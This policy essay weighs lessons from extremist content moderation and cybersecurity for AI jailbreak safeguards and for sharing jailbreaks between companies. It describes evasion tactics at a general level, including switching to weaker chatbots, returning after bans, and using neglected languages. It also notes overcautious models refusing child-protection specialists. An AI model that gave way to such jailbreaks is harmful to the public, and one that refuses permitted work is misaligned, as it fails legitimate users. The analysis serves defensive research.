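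If attackers switch to weaker models, strengthening the safeguards on the best-defended model adds little. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times as expensive to jailbreak wouldn't stop someone who is just as happy with answers from Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI estimates costs far less to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other leading developers already use. The prediction that attackers will switch would be wrong if one company tightened its safeguards and misuse of weaker models did not rise. Most known cases of misuse still involve popular chatbots, but those chatbots often answered, so the users had no reason to switch.

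Banned AI users will probably come back, as banned users did on Telegram after Europol's campaigns. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, and Boko Haram's units switched accounts when a company blocked one. These cases show that people can return, but not how often they do. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of appeals, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Like a platform's removal totals, these figures leave out people the company failed to recognise. A company could instead pay testers to get banned and then try to return. If few of them succeeded, even with several weeks and some money, that would be evidence against the prediction.

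The moderation record suggests that AI safeguards will be weaker in neglected languages and subjects. On TikTok, Islamic State accounts apparently survived because they posted in Kurdish. There is good evidence for the prediction about subjects. AISI found biology better defended than other areas, and the models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot refused requests about explosives far more often than requests about avoiding detection. The prediction about languages may not hold, because a platform has to find reviewers and real examples for each language, whereas Anthropic used software to translate its classifiers' training examples. Some experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops hoped that generative AI would help moderate languages that lack human reviewers. Researchers could test the prediction about languages by giving a model the same harmful requests in 50 languages. Roughly equal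 refusal rates, with and without jailbreaks, would show that it is wrong.

Blocking a known attack probably won't stop its variants. Facebook had a hash of the Christchurch video, but about a fifth of the copies it removed on the first day had got past its filter at upload. Some AI defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have also failed when attackers adapted to them.

Some evidence already contradicts the strongest version of this prediction. FAR.AI combined known jailbreaks in many ways and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so those safeguards can stop many variants. A harder test would leave whole types of jailbreak out of a classifier's training and give experts several weeks to adapt those types. If the experts still failed, the comparison with altered videos would be misleading.

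Finally, the 2019 campaign against jihadist channels on Telegram suggests that sustained joint action should work better than a single purge. There is no equivalent result for AI. To produce one, companies would have to record when each first saw a jailbreak and when each blocked it. The prediction would fail if companies that shared jailbreaks with each other blocked them no faster than companies that did not.

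### Sharing jailbreaks between companies

AI companies have a system for exchanging jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It is the nearest equivalent to the shared database of propaganda hashes. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to voluntarily share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to them, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

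AI companies made their agreement sooner than the platforms formed GIFCT. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025), a former member of TikTok's safety team points out that GIFCT came only after years of Islamic State content. The AI agreement came 28 months after the release of ChatGPT.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they shared or how quickly anyone blocked them, whereas GIFCT publishes the size of its database.

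Sharing jailbreaks is also riskier than sharing hashes, because a stolen collection of jailbreaks would contain working attacks, while stolen hashes would be of little use to most extremists. A hash can find a video on any platform that uses the same hash format, but a jailbreak for one model may not work on another, so each company has to test it and then adjust its own safeguards. A jailbreak can be more informative than a hash, though, because it may reveal a weakness that many other attacks could use.

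The case for sharing warnings about attacks is familiar from cybersecurity. An article quoted in Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) argues that sharing raises attackers' costs by giving them less time and fewer chances to reuse their tools. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and the companies would independently notice and block it after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. The attacker could use it for a total of 100 days across the four models. If the first company warned the others and they blocked the jailbreak on day 12, the total would fall to 46 days.

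That benefit depends on which companies take part. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers, so the agreement evidently left out part of the industry. An attacker who fails at four companies can still try a fifth. Rivalry may make wider sharing harder. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the American models' answers. Companies may hesitate to share a list of their weaknesses with a competitor they accuse of copying them.

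Independent researchers who find a jailbreak have trouble reporting it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Gleave and others, finds that among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete way to report one. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers. Even so, the developers dispute how serious its findings are, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act.

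A common rating scale could settle some of those disputes. Anthropic's draft adds up scores for four things: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Users can raise the calculated level if it seems too low, but can't lower it. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system based on similar considerations, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

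More formal cooperation may follow. OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. A body run by the best-resourced companies could agree on standards quickly, but it would have little power over a competitor that refused to join.

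### Content moderation or cybersecurity?

Several trust and safety specialists have argued that AI developers are relearning what platforms already know. In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture at Stanford University, Stamos (2026) told students that trust and safety has decades of practical experience with problems that AI safety "is just discovering". Forum AI's essay compares the AI industry to social media in about 2010. Vykhrest draws five lessons from the platforms' mistakes, including that companies should put subject specialists on their safety teams, build in protections from the start and publish their failures.

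Much of this advice is about organising safety work and would be sensible even if nobody ever attacked a model. Forum AI makes a more specific claim, that companies should invest mainly in training models to exercise good judgement, and that heavy reliance on filtering answers is a sign that something earlier has failed. The evidence on jailbreaks suggests otherwise. Simple jailbreaks defeated DeepSeek's refusal training, and the models that did best in FAR.AI's tests rely on several layers of classifiers. Forum AI also has an interest in the argument, because its business is evaluating models' answers. Its advice may still be right for the great majority of users, who never try a jailbreak.

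Kelley and colleagues' workshops are the broadest source on what trust and safety specialists expect. The researchers, most of whom work for Google, brought together experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants expected AI to help attackers first and defenders later. One extremism expert described people using image generators to work fragments of terrorist propaganda into landscapes, so that followers recognise the fragments but moderation software misses them. Kelley and colleagues suggest that specialists who deal with coded content like this every day could supply the examples AI developers need to test their safeguards. Because each field had only one group of experts, the workshops are better evidence of what worries specialists than of how common any problem is.

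Others prefer to compare jailbreaks with software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Anthropic modelled its jailbreak scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which companies use to rate software flaws. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The article argues that AI companies have reached a conclusion that software security specialists reached years ago.

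Cybersecurity is a better comparison than moderation for the attacker's side. A hacker, like someone attacking an AI safeguard, needs no audience, may need to succeed only once, and can keep a method secret. But cybersecurity is less useful for predicting what happens after a fix. A programmer can often correct faulty code so that the same attack never works again, while a retrained classifier may still miss a reworded request and may block more innocent ones. Moderation is a better guide to those errors, to banned users who return, and to requests whose meaning depends on who is asking.

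The two fields also have similar histories. The Atlantic Council's paper recommends cybersecurity as a model for trust and safety, and recounts how mistrust between companies and fears of breaking competition law delayed American legislation on sharing information about cyber threats until 2015. AI companies face the same legal worry, and the Frontier Model Forum says its information-sharing system complies with competition law.

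### Reasons for optimism, and their limits

AI companies have several advantages that platforms lacked when Islamic State supporters first began using them. They can check each answer before the user sees all of it, limit their models' most dangerous abilities to vetted customers, and fix a weakness for everyone at once. They can also widen what Anthropic calls the safety margin, which means blocking any request that doesn't look clearly safe. This stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, some of which vetted access can restore.

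The extremists researchers have observed also mostly use methods that take little effort, and many don't disguise their posts at all. If simple requests and published jailbreaks stopped working, most of these people would need skills they have never shown. Safeguards have plenty of room to improve here, since the models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot often helped users who merely claimed to be researchers.

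But not everyone needs those skills, because a few trained people can serve a whole organisation, as they did in Boko Haram's factions. Members can also easily try a different chatbot. A safeguard can therefore make a company's model much harder to misuse without making an attack much harder to plan.

Strict safeguards can also drive away legitimate users. Kelley and colleagues give the example of a model that avoids every sensitive topic involving children, and so refuses to help child-protection specialists. Those specialists may turn to open-weight models, which can be less secure. The researchers suggest giving approved organisations special access, much as Anthropic does in cybersecurity.

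Open-weight models are the hardest problem for the optimistic view. When a platform closes a channel, its owner has to rebuild an audience, but a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does. Stamos describes a ratchet, in which each release permanently raises what anyone can do with AI unsupervised. He also presents the case that open release gives more people access to AI and lets independent researchers study its safety. In July 2024 a US government report advised against restricting open-weight models as capable as those available then. Models are much more capable now, so that advice is a poor guide to today's models.

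Safeguards on the leading closed models therefore only delay misuse, and the value of the delay depends on the danger. Security teams with early access to a powerful model can use the months before open-weight models catch up to find and repair software flaws, and those repairs will still work when attackers get a similar model. Explosives have no comparable fix, so a few months' delay does little once the same help is free to download.
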